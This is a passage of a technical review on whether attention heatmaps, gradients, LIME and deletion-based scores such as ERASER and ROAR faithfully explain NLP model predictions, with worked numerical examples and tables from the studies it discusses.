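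The proof does show that part of a heatmap can have no effect on the output. Brunner and colleagues split the weights into a component that doesn't affect the head's output and a remainder, which they called effective attention. In BERT, the raw weights and effective attention are identical for texts of up to 64 tokens and diverge as texts get longer. In the middle layers, the peak on the separator marker disappeared from effective attention, which agrees with what Kobayashi and colleagues found using a different method. Effective attention can be negative and need not sum to one, so it is awkward to display as shading. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a version whose weights are non-negative and sum to one.

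### Classification, sentence pairs and translation

The causes so far lie inside the model. In *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019) argued that the task also matters, and that the dispute had focused on the wrong one, single-text classification. In that task, each word's attention score depends only on the word's own encoded vector. They regarded the weight as a gate controlling how much of that vector passes through, and concluded that it doesn't reflect the reasoning behind the prediction. When a model answers a question about a passage, by contrast, the weights on the passage also depend on the question.

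To test this, they replaced the learned weights in several ways. The table gives the change in accuracy, or in BLEU for translation.

| Task | Score with learned weights | Equal weights in training and testing | Equal weights in testing only | Shuffled weights in testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News articles | 96.4 | −0.1 | −0.7 | −0.9 |
| IMDB film reviews | 90.7 | −0.8 | −6.3 | −5.1 |
| Yelp reviews | 66.7 | −0.5 | −6.3 | −7.8 |
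| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 75.7 | −41.8 | −42.9 | −41.0 |
| CNN news questions | 63.4 | −30.8 | −55.9 | −54.8 |
| English–German captions | 31.3 | −10.4 | −29.4 | −29.7 |

The IMDB and Yelp rows add a result missing from Wiegreffe and Pinter's comparison with equal weights. Training a classifier with equal weights lowers its score by less than a point, but replacing learned weights after training lowers it by about six. A classifier with learned weights therefore uses them, even though the task doesn't require them.

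The much larger losses on sentence pairs and news questions partly result from the models' design. The output layer receives only the weighted average of the first text's vectors, so the second text can influence the answer only through the weights. With equal weights, the classifier cannot use the second sentence, and its accuracy on SNLI falls to 33.9%, about what guessing among three labels would achieve. The translation result is more informative because the decoder still has the words it has already produced, yet it loses a third of its BLEU score when trained with equal weights.

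Attention weights aren't necessarily a faithful explanation just because the model needs them. Jain and Wallace found a mean τ of only 0.20 between attention and gradients on the CNN questions, lower than on film reviews. The gate argument is also weak in the other direction, because a gate that let "waste" through and blocked "the" would be a fair record of what the classifier used. The results for different tasks are good reason not to generalise from film reviews to translation, but they don't identify a task on which one can trust a heatmap without testing it.

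### The case for saliency methods

Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, asked why anyone would repair attention when other methods could already identify the important inputs. In most papers in the dispute, researchers wanted to know which input words mattered most for a prediction, and they wrote, usually without saying so, for a developer who needs a faithful answer. Input saliency methods, including gradients and leave-one-out, are designed to answer this question. They follow the whole calculation from the input words to the output, while an attention weight reflects a single step in the middle. Bastings and Filippova also found it ironic that researchers judged attention by comparing it with gradients when they could have used the gradients instead.

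Attention's remaining advantage was a small gain in convenience, because computing a gradient takes one line of code and one additional backward pass through the network.

A plain gradient measures sensitivity, which is different from saliency, or how much the actual input contributed. If a model computes 3x₁ + x₂ with inputs x₁ = 0.1 and x₂ = 2, the gradients are 3 and 1, but the contributions are 0.3 and 2. Multiplying each gradient by its input gives the contributions.

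Gradients also become small when the model is confident. At an output of 0.02, the slope of the function σ is about 0.02, compared with 0.25 at its steepest. Integrated gradients deals with this by averaging the gradient along a path from a neutral baseline b, such as a text of zero vectors, to the actual input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · (1/m) Σₖ ∇ᵢ f(b + (k/m)(x − b)), for k = 1 to m

The path passes through inputs where the model's prediction is still uncertain and the gradient is larger. The result depends on the baseline, and there is no single correct choice.

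Bastings and Filippova endorsed no particular saliency method and conceded that some had proved unreliable. Deleting a word can change the output merely because the damaged text is unlike anything in the training data. A list with one number per word also cannot show that two words matter only in combination, as "not" and "good" might. They still preferred saliency methods to attention weights because saliency methods, even when they fail, are designed to show a developer which words influenced the output. I find no reply to this argument from later researchers who defended attention, who mostly addressed a different question.

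### Evidence in favour of attention

Bastings and Filippova accept studying what attention heads do as a legitimate research goal. They also cite an experiment in which heatmaps from attention trained on human guidance helped people finish a task faster, a setting where an explanation only has to be useful to the person reading it.

Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022), in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, tested whether the encoded vectors with the largest attention weights contain the most information about the model's output. They measured this with mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For each dataset, they collected the vectors that ranked first by attention in their texts, then those that ranked second, and so on. They sorted the vectors into clusters and estimated the mutual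 information between the clusters at each rank and the output. They then compared the order by attention with the order by information, using a version of Kendall's τ that counts the top ranks more heavily.

For a bidirectional LSTM with the usual attention formula, the average τ was 0.92. Across all the encoders Wen and colleagues tested, the average was 0.80 with the usual formula but only 0.45 with the dot-product version, the type used in transformers. The correlation persisted when they froze the encoded vectors and trained a new attention layer on them, but usually fell sharply when they froze the attention weights and retrained the rest. The attention layer had evidently learned to find informative vectors.

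This supports Wiegreffe and Pinter's finding that ordinary training produces meaningful weights, but it is weaker support for reading a heatmap. The measure pools vectors from many texts by rank, so it shows that top-ranked vectors are informative on average, but not whether the ranking is right for a given review. It also covers only the encoded vectors, as Wen and colleagues acknowledged, so it doesn't connect the weights to the words a heatmap shades.

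Wen and colleagues' adversarial test has the same limitation. With models trained as in Wiegreffe and Pinter's experiment, τ fell by at most 0.09, and Wen and colleagues took this small drop as a sign that attention is robust. But if two quite different heatmaps of the same texts score almost equally well, a user cannot use the score to decide which one to believe.

A developer can train a model to produce a reassuring attention heatmap that hides its reliance on particular words. *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (Pruthi et al., 2020) demonstrated this and showed that the weights misled people who saw them.

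### Intervening on attention in language models

Most of the evidence about attention in transformers comes from observing where the weights fall. But a word that receives much attention may matter to the prediction because its vector is informative, and not necessarily because of the attention. To find out whether the attention matters, a researcher has to change it and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

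Bastings and Filippova report an objection in principle by Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten that nobody can intervene on attention in a neural network while holding everything else constant. This is clearly true of a model with many layers, since new weights in one layer change the vectors that all later layers receive. An experiment can still measure the total effect of the change, which is enough to test a claim that more attention to certain words would improve predictions.

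In language models, which predict the next word, average attention falls steeply with distance. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, tested the hypothesis that articles, prepositions and punctuation act as relays that carry context across a clause. They added a constant δ to the attention scores of these tokens before the softmax, in every layer and head. If the relays work through attention, strengthening it should help the model use context.

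With δ = 2, attention to function words rose by 16% to 24%. GPT-2 and the one-billion-parameter LLaMA 3.2 showed no significant improvement. OPT-1.3B gained up to 2.8 percentage points at short distances and lost up to 1.5 at longer ones, so its overall change was about zero. The three-billion-parameter LLaMA did worse, but only two runs support that result.

Inserting new commas at clause boundaries worked better than adding attention to existing tokens. At a distance of 80 tokens in GPT-2, inserted commas lowered the probability of the target word by 0.007, while the same number of random content words lowered it by 0.029. Dangal and Shakya explained that a new comma gets its own vector, computed from the preceding text, whereas extra attention only amplifies vectors that already exist. They concluded that function words contribute through what their vectors contain. However, the commas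 and the random words also differed in position, since the commas went at clause boundaries and the words went into random positions.

The null result is informative, but less so than the preprint claims. Adding 2 to a score multiplies the weight by 7.4 before the softmax rescales it, yet the rise was at most 24%, so the intervention was far weaker than its setting suggests. Dangal and Shakya confirmed the rise only at a distance of five tokens, but their argument depends most on the lack of benefit at 40 to 90 tokens. Adding the same amount to the scores in every head could also help some heads and harm others.

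They cite a retrieval test as further evidence that the decline of attention with distance doesn't determine performance. At 80 tokens, OPT-1.3B picked the right name over three distractors in 84.0% of trials, and the smaller LLaMA did so in 58.5%. But LLaMA, which did worse, also had the steeper decline in attention, so this comparison fits the relationship they say it contradicts.

Other interventions act on whole heads. Kadem and Zheng (2026) review this work in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* and argue that displays of attention can suggest hypotheses, but only an intervention can test them. In one of their examples, from 2025, Basile and colleagues reversed the contribution of heads associated with colour and found that a model describing images left colours out. This result provides causal evidence, which a heatmap cannot, and is compatible with the null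 results for function words, because reversing a head changes the vectors it passes on, whereas adding δ changes only how much weight each position gets.

Kadem and Zheng also describe problems with switching a head off. The remaining heads may take over its function, so a head that the model normally uses can appear unnecessary. The model may also enter a state that never arises in normal operation and fail for reasons unrelated to what the head does.

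## Faithfulness separated from plausibility, 2020

By 2020, researchers had tested attention weights in several ways without agreeing on what a faithful explanation must do. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an opinion paper without experiments, Jacovi and Goldberg reviewed these tests and found that they shared no consistent definition of faithfulness. Most papers didn't name the quality they were evaluating.

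Jacovi and Goldberg thought this confusion was dangerous. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. If the model relied on the defendant's postcode but the explanation lists earlier convictions, the judge has no reason to object, whereas an odd explanation might have raised doubts. Expertise offers little protection, since Kaur and colleagues had found in 2019 that data scientists also trust explanations too readily.

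### What people can and cannot judge

Jacovi and Goldberg advised researchers to state which quality they are testing, and to keep human judgement out of any test of faithfulness. People who rate an explanation can only compare it with their own idea of a good reason. If they already understood the model, they wouldn't need the explanation. (Very simple models are an exception, because anyone can work out by hand what each word adds to the score of a linear classifier.)

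They also ruled out tests that use gold labels, the correct answers supplied by people. An explanation of a wrong prediction should be as faithful as an explanation of a right one, but these tests reward explanations of what the model should have done. In *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) showed how much a model's reasoning can differ from a person's. They trained a BERT model to answer multiple-choice questions about a passage, which it did with 65.7% accuracy, then replaced the questions with empty strings. The model kept its original answer in 64.0% of cases. Some of these matches are due to chance, and the model may still use a question when it has one. But a person marking the evidence for an answer would start from the question, so human rationales are a poor standard for judging explanations of this model.

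Ju and colleagues still left human rationales a limited role. A method based on gradients or deletions has no access to human annotations, so if its results match those annotations, the match probably comes from the model. A mismatch is much less informative, because the model may have used evidence that seems absurd to people.

In another guideline, Jacovi and Goldberg advised checking designers' claims that their models are inherently interpretable with the same tests used for any other explanation, since researchers had once made this claim about attention.

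### A useful heatmap with nothing true in it

Many researchers evaluate explanations by whether they help people do a task. To show why this doesn't measure faithfulness, Jacovi and Goldberg imagined a system that shades random content words when the model's output is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find shaded words more convincing than shaded punctuation, so they trust the correct outputs and do better at their task. Yet the shading has nothing to do with how the model reached its output.

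Suppose a classifier labels 80 of 100 film reviews correctly, and its explanations shade punctuation only in the 20 reviews it gets wrong. A user who accepts every label gets 80 right, while one who reverses the label whenever punctuation is shaded gets all 100. A real system can't identify its errors perfectly, but imperfect shading can still raise the user's score. If it shades punctuation for 12 of the 20 errors and 8 of the 80 correct labels, the user who reverses shaded labels gets 72 + 12 = 84 right.

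Jacovi and Goldberg's claim that any correlation between plausibility and the model's accuracy will improve users' performance is too strong. If the system shades punctuation for only 6 of the errors and the same 8 correct labels, a user who reverses those labels ends up with 78 correct, two fewer than without the heatmap. To benefit, the user would have to reread the suspicious reviews. Their main point still holds, because a heatmap can be a good warning of errors even if it is wrong about every word.

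### The model assumption

Because nobody has a record of a model's reasoning, existing tests of faithfulness rely on assumptions. Jacovi and Goldberg identified three without endorsing them.

According to the model assumption, two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process, so a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for models that make the same predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversaries provide such a test, since they are trained to imitate a classifier's outputs with different attention weights. It also follows that an explanation is unfaithful if it leads to different decisions from the model's. When the explanation is itself a small model, such as a decision tree, researchers can measure its fidelity, the share of inputs on which its output matches the original model's. For other explanations, they can ask people to guess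 the model's output from the input and the explanation.

The assumption fails even in simple arithmetic. One program may add a and b and then add c, while another adds b and c and then adds a. They always return the same total, but faithful accounts of their steps must differ, so the first corollary would rule them out. Classifiers can differ even more, because researchers compare them only on a limited set of texts. If "waste" and "boring" always occurred together in those texts, a classifier that used one word would agree on every text with a classifier that used the other. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that models of indistinguishable accuracy can have contradictory explanations for the same input.

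### The prediction assumption

The prediction assumption is that, on similar inputs, a single model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar. Under this assumption, an explanation method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for similar inputs with similar outputs.

Robustness tests rely on this assumption. They change the input slightly, check that the output stays the same, and measure how much the explanation changes. Jacovi and Goldberg noted that such tests are hard to apply to text, because nobody can change a word by a tiny amount. Later researchers replaced words with synonyms instead. In one experiment described by Ju and colleagues, changing fewer than 10% of the words on average lowered the rank correlation between the old and new explanations by more than 20%. The experimenters concluded that LIME and integrated gradients are fragile.

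Ju and colleagues objected that the model's reasoning might have changed along with the words. In a two-class problem, even random reasoning gives the same label half the time. To check, they trained a select-then-predict model that classified single sentences from film reviews using only 20% of the words. They then searched for synonym substitutions that kept the label but changed the selected words as much as possible. With 10% of the words replaced, they found a version with no overlap between the old and new selections for 31.8% of the sentences, even when they counted synonyms as identical. With 20% replaced, the figure was 50.5%.

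These percentages measure how often a deliberate search succeeds, so ordinary rewording probably changes the selection less often. The part that selects the words may also have already determined the label, in which case the selected words wouldn't fully reveal the reasoning. Still, the predicting part received entirely different words in these cases and gave the same label. A faithful explanation of that part would have to change with the words, and a robustness test would penalize that change.

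### The linearity assumption

The third assumption is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that their contributions are independent. Its deliberately weak corollary is that a heatmap can be faithful under certain circumstances. Erasure tests depend on this assumption. Deleting the words with the darkest shading should change the prediction, and deleting the palest words should leave it the same.

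The phrase "used to be my favorite", from a Yelp review that Ju and colleagues discuss, shows how the assumption can fail. Suppose a classifier ignores "my" and scores "favorite" alone at 2, "used to be" alone at 0, the two together at −1, and an empty text at 0. Deleting "favorite" raises the score from −1 to 0, so its leave-one-out contribution is −1. Deleting "used to be" raises the score from −1 to 2, so its contribution is −3. The heatmap marks both as negative but doesn't show that "favorite" is positive by itself. The two contributions also add up to −4, although the whole phrase lowers the score by only 1.

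### The attention dispute under the three assumptions

Jacovi and Goldberg placed Jain and Wallace's alternative heatmaps under the prediction assumption because the heatmaps are different explanations of similar decisions. They thought Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply depended more on the model assumption. They listed Serrano and Smith's removal of attention weights among the erasure tests, which assume linearity.

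Jain and Wallace's experiment fits its category only loosely. It substituted different attention weights, which arguably turned the classifier into a slightly different model with the same output, rather than comparing two similar inputs.

The classification also shows a gap in the argument from trained adversaries. Each adversary had its own encoder and attention layer, so it may have reached the same labels by a different process. If so, two different heatmaps could both be faithful, each to its own model. The adversaries are evidence against attention only under the model assumption, that models with the same predictions use the same process, which is false in general.

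### Does losing information make an explanation unfaithful?

Jacovi and Goldberg noticed that most of these tests end with a counterexample and the conclusion that a method is not faithful. They expected this to continue for every method, and called a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" that nobody is likely to find. An explanation approximates the model's reasoning, so by definition it loses information. By the pigeonhole principle (if there are more pigeons than holes, some must share), the explanation will differ from the reasoning on some inputs.

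The argument has a gap, because an explanation can leave something out without being wrong. If there are fewer possible explanations than possible processes, some processes must share an explanation, but that explanation may be true of all of them. For example, suppose a linear classifier adds up one weight per word. Let P be the total of the positive weights in a review and N the total size of the negative ones. The explanation "The label is positive when P exceeds N" doesn't mention any individual word, but it is correct for every review.

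*Abstracting Causal Models* (2018) had already treated such cases in general, studying when a simple causal model can leave out details while "still being faithful to a more detailed model". Changing a variable in the simple model must have the same result as making the corresponding change in the detailed one. For example, setting N to zero corresponds to setting all the negative weights to zero, and both models then give the same label.

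For heatmaps, however, Jacovi and Goldberg were largely right. A reader who treats the shading as independent contributions will sometimes get a false answer. In the Yelp example, the numbers for the two parts would have to be −1 and −3 to predict the single deletions, but they would have to sum to −1, not −4, to predict the deletion of both. The error comes from representing an interaction as a sum, and an explanation in another form could avoid it.

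### Degrees of faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg thought perfect faithfulness was out of reach, so they asked for ways to establish when a method is "sufficiently faithful" to be useful in practice. They proposed grading methods on two scales. The first covers models and tasks, so a method might be adequate for film reviews but not for question answering. The second covers regions of the input space, down to single inputs, so a user could rely on some of a method's explanations even if others are wrong. In the earlier diabetes results, the attention weights mattered for notes labelled diabetic and hardly at all for the rest, which suggests why the second scale is needed.

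Jacovi and Goldberg proposed grading faithfulness on a scale but left the formulas to others, and any such grade still requires a way to measure faithfulness. A score of 0.8 from a robustness test, for example, still depends on the prediction assumption, which holds that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. An average score can also hide an unfaithful explanation in an individual case, and a judge needs to know whether the explanation is faithful for the defendant in court.

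They also did not specify who decides how much faithfulness is sufficient. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) makes the answer depend on the use case, suggesting that safety may require a perfectly faithful account for some inputs, while faithfulness matters less for others. *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (2024) draws a similar line between scientists looking for hypotheses, who can start with correlations and test them later, and people who need the reasons for a particular decision. This is sensible, but someone still has to set the threshold for each use. The company that sells a risk model, the judge who consults it and the defendant would probably choose different thresholds, and a misleading explanation harms the defendant most. Researchers can measure the error, but how much of it to accept in court is a legal and political decision.

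### Causal definitions

Later in 2020, Jacovi and Goldberg revised their definition in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*. Under the new definition, an explanation method is faithful if it accurately describes causal information about the decision process. They added a separate requirement that the model behave as people who see the explanation would expect. They did not want to use plausibility as this requirement, because people consult an explanation to understand a decision, not to be persuaded that it was right.

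A causal definition of faithfulness can avoid the model assumption, because researchers can change a model's intermediate values as well as compare its outputs. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the usual test, the interchange intervention. Researchers copy an internal value from a run on one input into a run on another, make the matching swap in the simpler model that serves as the explanation, and compare the effects. The share of swaps with matching effects measures how faithful the explanation is.

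A single swap of intermediate values distinguishes the two adding programs, even though their outputs are identical. Suppose a, b and c are 1, 2 and 3 in one run and 4, 5 and 0 in another. If the explanation "add a and b first" is right, copying the intermediate value from the second run into the first should give 9 + 3 = 12. The program that adds b and c first has an intermediate value of 5 in both runs, so its total stays at 6. *Causal Abstraction* presents this approach as an answer to the call for grading. It lets researchers choose how to measure similarity, which interventions to test and how to combine the results. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) likewise scores an explanation by how far its outputs differ from the network's under matched interventions.

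Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, needed no access to the model's internals. They measured the effect of a concept, such as the ambiance described in a restaurant review, as the average change in the model f's prediction when the concept changes from t to t′ and its confounders stay fixed:

effect = E[f(x) | do(T = t′)] − E[f(x) | do(T = t)]

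Here "do" means setting the concept deliberately rather than selecting reviews that happen to have it. A method is order-faithful if it ranks any two such changes in the same order as their true effects. For example, if the true effects are 0.4 and 0.3, a method that scores them 10 and 1 is still order-faithful. Gat and colleagues regard this property as necessary for faithfulness, and give the example of checking whether a hiring model gives gender more weight than experience.

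They proved that explanations from approximate counterfactuals, texts rewritten to change just one concept, are always order-faithful if the rewritten texts give the right prediction on average. A language model asked to do the rewriting may not meet that condition. They also proved that any method using only observed data can fail, because for a suitably chosen model, adding a hidden cause can reverse the true order of two effects without changing the method's explanations. This is another proof by counterexample, the pattern that Jacovi and Goldberg had called unproductive, and it does not show how often such methods fail.

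For explanations that a model writes itself, *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) separates "explanatory" faithfulness, which requires the text to reflect how the model decided, from "causal" faithfulness, which also requires the prediction to depend on the text. Only an explanation written before the answer can meet the second standard. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) defines faithfulness as how closely each concept's causal effect on the answer matches the effect that the model's explanations imply. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) applies the 2020 distinction to written descriptions of a model's internal states. A description of a model deciding to soften bad news is highly plausible, but it could be unfaithful unless researchers have checked its predictions by intervening on the model.

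Madsen and colleagues call an explanation faithful only relative to a particular model, a set of interventions and a tolerance ξ. If an intervention changes the model's score by Δ and the explanation predicts a change of Δ̂, then |Δ − Δ̂| must not exceed ξ. Someone still has to choose ξ, but readers can see the choice. The leave-one-out heatmap of "used to be my favorite" correctly predicts the effect of each single deletion. For the deletion of both parts, it predicts a rise of 4 when the true rise is 1, so it fails at any tolerance below 3.

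Their company, Guide Labs, develops a language model designed to meet this definition. The model computes part of each output score as a sum of contributions from named concepts and reports the remainder separately, so the breakdown is exact by construction. Madsen and colleagues don't claim that this makes the whole model understandable, and they distinguish causal from semantic faithfulness. If an internal variable labelled "sports" also carries information about gender, its calculated effect on the output can be correct even though its label misleads the reader.

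They also require that the model be trained to handle the interventions, which rules out deleting words from the input of a classifier trained only on complete texts.

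## Scoring explanations by deleting text, 2016–2025

Since 2016, researchers have most often tested an explanation's faithfulness by deleting the words it marks as important, running the model again and measuring how far its confidence falls. This works for any classifier and any method of marking words, and it needs no human judgement, which Jacovi and Goldberg wanted to keep out of tests of faithfulness. But deleting words gives the model damaged text, and researchers still disagree about how to interpret the model's output on such text.

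### Erasing words and vector entries

In *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, Li and colleagues erased single words, single entries of word vectors and single hidden units of a network. They used one formula for the importance of all three:

importance = (1/|E|) Σ (L₋ − L) / L

Here L is the model's loss on an example (minus the logarithm of the probability it gives the correct label), L₋ is the loss after the erasure, and |E| is the number of examples. (The printed formula has the opposite sign, but the tables follow this one.)

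Dividing by L makes the scores hard to compare. A word scores more than 50 if deleting it lowers the probability of the correct label from 0.99 to 0.59, but only about 2 if the probability falls from 0.60 to 0.20. This may partly explain why "masterpiece" scored 104 in their best model and "waste" only 4.6. Later researchers mostly used the plain difference in probability, which is 0.40 in both cases.

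Li and colleagues experimented with GloVe, a ready-made set of word vectors with 50 entries per word, on tasks such as labelling parts of speech. In almost every task, the 31st entry mattered far more than the rest. When they removed it and retrained the network, the 26th entry became dominant. When they removed both and retrained again, performance did not drop, so the original network had depended on information that the task did not require. Erasing an entry from a trained model therefore measures how much that model relies on it, which is what an explanation of a prediction is about. Retraining without the entry measures whether the data make it necessary. The difference between these two measurements came up again in later disputes.

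### Confident answers to senseless questions

If a few words account for a prediction, deleting the unimportant words should leave only those few. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) tried this in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* by repeatedly removing the least important word from an input for as long as the model gave the same answer.

One of their models answered questions about a passage. Asked "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", it gave the correct answer with a confidence of 0.78. When the procedure reduced the question to the word "did", the model gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.91. A search for the shortest questions that kept the model's answer left an average of 2.3 words. In the SNLI sentence pairs, it left an average of 1.5 words of the second sentence.

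People could not reliably guess the answers from the reduced questions, even with the complete passage. Feng and colleagues gave crowd workers 200 questions that the model had answered correctly. The workers scored an F1 of 80.6 with the full questions and 31.7 with the reduced ones. They had almost no preference when asked to choose between a reduced question and one cut to the same number of words by random deletion.

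Feng and colleagues blamed overconfidence. Training rewards a model for being confident in the right answer on complete inputs but doesn't teach it to be uncertain about fragments. In one example, a passage named the practice grounds of two football teams, and the question asked where the Broncos practised. The procedure removed "Broncos" first, and the model's confidence hardly changed. A leave-one-out heatmap would leave "Broncos" pale. Readers would find this implausible, but it would correctly show that the model was not relying on the word.

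The heatmaps were also unstable. In a question about a company that won a free advertisement, "advertisement" went from the most important word to the least important after the procedure removed only one other word, the one ranked lowest.

As a remedy, Feng and colleagues trained their models further to be as uncertain as possible on the reduced inputs while keeping their answers on the full ones. They maximised

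Σ log f(y | x) + λ Σ H(f(· | x̃))

where x̃ is a reduced input and H is the entropy of the model's output, which is highest when all answers are equally likely. Accuracy stayed about the same, and the average reduced question grew from 2.3 to 5.0 words.

### The ERASER benchmark

Until 2019, each group tested its explanations on its own data with its own measures. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) collected seven datasets with human rationales and proposed common scores. One dataset is the film reviews with Zaidan and Eisner's highlights. The others cover clinical trial reports, yes/no questions about Wikipedia articles, claims to check against a source, reading comprehension, common-sense questions and sentence pairs. Average length ranges from 16 tokens for the sentence pairs to almost 4,800 for the trial reports.

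Some of the scores measure plausibility by comparing a model's rationale with a human one. Requiring an exact match would be too strict, so a passage counts as a match if the words it shares with a human passage make up more than half of their union. If a person marks "what a waste of time" and the model marks "waste of time", they share three of five words, so the overlap is 0.6 and the passage counts. For methods that score every word, DeYoung and colleagues used the area under the precision–recall curve, which is high when the words people marked rank near the top.

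To measure faithfulness, they used two scores based on deletion. Let m(x) be the probability that the model gives its predicted class for the full text x, and let r be the rationale. Then

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

The text without r is what Zaidan and colleagues called a contrast example in 2007, but here it is used to test a model instead of training it. Suppose the model gives the film review a 0.90 probability of being negative, which falls to 0.40 without "waste of time" and to 0.85 with only those words. Comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50, and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05. High comprehensiveness and low sufficiency are good, so this rationale does well on both. Sufficiency can also be negative. If Feng and colleagues' one-word question were a rationale, its sufficiency would be 0.78 − 0.91 = −0.13, which counts as better than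 the score of 0 for keeping the whole question.

A heatmap doesn't show where the rationale ends, so DeYoung and colleagues deleted the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words in turn and averaged the falls in probability. If the probability in the example drops from 0.90 to 0.88, 0.70, 0.55, 0.40 and 0.30, the falls are 0.02, 0.20, 0.35, 0.50 and 0.60, which average 0.33. Their formula has a sixth term, evidently for deleting nothing, which would lower the average to 0.28. Scores from different papers are comparable only if the papers used the same version of the formula.

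The next table gives some of their results for a classifier that combines BERT with an LSTM and an attention layer. The random rows give the results when the words are ranked randomly.

| Dataset | Method | Agreement with people | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| | Gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| | LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
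| | Random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |
| Claims (FEVER) | Attention | 0.235 | 0.037 | 0.122 |
| | Gradient | 0.232 | 0.059 | 0.136 |
| | LIME | 0.291 | 0.212 | 0.014 |
| | Random | 0.244 | 0.034 | 0.122 |
| Sentence pairs (e-SNLI) | Attention | 0.395 | 0.105 | 0.583 |
| | Gradient | 0.416 | 0.180 | 0.472 |
| | LIME | 0.513 | 0.437 | 0.389 |
| | Random | 0.357 | 0.081 | 0.487 |

On film reviews, the words attention ranked highest agreed best with people's choices, but deleting the words LIME chose hurt the model's predictions more. DeYoung and colleagues took this as further evidence that attention can be plausible without being faithful. The pattern held on five of the seven datasets. On the other two, the claims and the sentence pairs, LIME also agreed better with people. Attention did badly on every measure for both datasets. It was hardly better than random on the claims, and its sufficiency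 was worse than random on the sentence pairs.

LIME ranks words by the effect of deleting them, so scores based on deletion are bound to favour it over attention or gradients. Its lead on these scores is a good reason to use LIME to predict the effect of deletions, but it isn't independent evidence that LIME describes how the model handles complete text.

### Damaged text as an out-of-distribution input

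Deleting a fifth of the words in a review produces an out-of-distribution input, one unlike the texts an ordinary classifier was trained on. The classifier's output may then change because the text is damaged, as well as because evidence is missing. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be in image classification. Their network classified 76.7% of ordinary test images correctly, but only 0.5% when they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour. A new network trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.5%. Most of the information had survived in the remaining pixels, but the original network couldn't use it.

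They concluded that a fair test requires retraining the model, and called their procedure ROAR, for "remove and retrain". It ranks the pixels of every training and test image using the method under test, replaces the highest-ranked fraction, trains a new network from scratch and measures its accuracy. If the method is good, accuracy should fall quickly as more pixels are replaced. Plain gradients and integrated gradients did no better than random rankings, though some methods that combine many noisy gradient maps did much better.

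Retraining has a cost besides computing time. The new network is not the one that the explanations were about, as Hooker and colleagues acknowledged. They argued that if accuracy drops after retraining, the original network very probably used the removed pixels too. They also gave a small artificial example to show that tests without retraining can go wrong, but it can be taken as evidence against them. Each data point has 16 features,

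x = a z/10 + d η + ε/10

where the sign of z determines the label, η is noise that all the features share, and ε is a little separate noise. Only the first four entries of a are not zero, so only four features contain any information about the label. Hooker and colleagues ranked the other twelve as the most important and deleted those first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as if this ranking were good. With retraining, it held until the informative features began to go.

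An example with two features shows why. Suppose, ignoring ε, that x₁ = 0.1z + η and x₂ = η. The second feature is uninformative about the label by itself, but x₁ − x₂ = 0.1z gives the label exactly, so a trained model will subtract x₂ to cancel the noise. Replacing x₂ with its average, zero, leaves the model with 0.1z + η, which is mostly noise. The test without retraining therefore correctly showed that the trained model depended on x₂, while ROAR's result was correct about the data.

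In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) made a similar point in reply. They wrote that when a single trained model's confidence falls after someone replaces words in its input, there is no doubt that the changed words caused the drop. A model trained on such inputs would be a different model.

They still thought out-of-distribution inputs were a problem, but for another reason. People expect an importance score to reflect what the model learned from its data, but on inputs unlike that data, the model's output depends heavily on things like the random seed. Their example is a BERT classifier trained on single words, such as "waste", each labelled positive or negative. The test deletes a word by replacing it with BERT's mask symbol, so every deletion leaves the same input, the mask symbol alone,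 which never occurred in the labelled data. Suppose the model gives "waste" a 0.95 probability of being negative. If the mask symbol happens to get 0.50, the importance of "waste" is 0.45. With another seed, the mask symbol might get 0.90 and the importance would be 0.05, although both models had learned the same thing about "waste".

Hase and colleagues' solution was to train the model on incomplete texts as well. For each training example, they added a copy that kept the original label but only 5% to 50% of the words, chosen at random. This lowered accuracy on complete texts by 0.7 points on average across six datasets and raised accuracy on incomplete texts by up to 22.9 points. It also nearly removed the differences between ways of deleting a word. In ordinary models, replacing words with BERT's mask symbol preserved up to ten points more accuracy than replacing them with vectors of zeros.

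The faithfulness scores also changed. The next table gives averages, multiplied by 100, for LIME and for a random search, which tries many random selections of words and keeps the one that scores best.

| Dataset and score | Method | Ordinary model | Model trained on damaged text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, sufficiency | LIME | 20.0 | 27.1 |
| | Random search | −1.5 | 15.4 |
| Yes/no questions, comprehensiveness | LIME | 52.0 | 36.3 |
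| | Random search | 55.8 | 31.6 |

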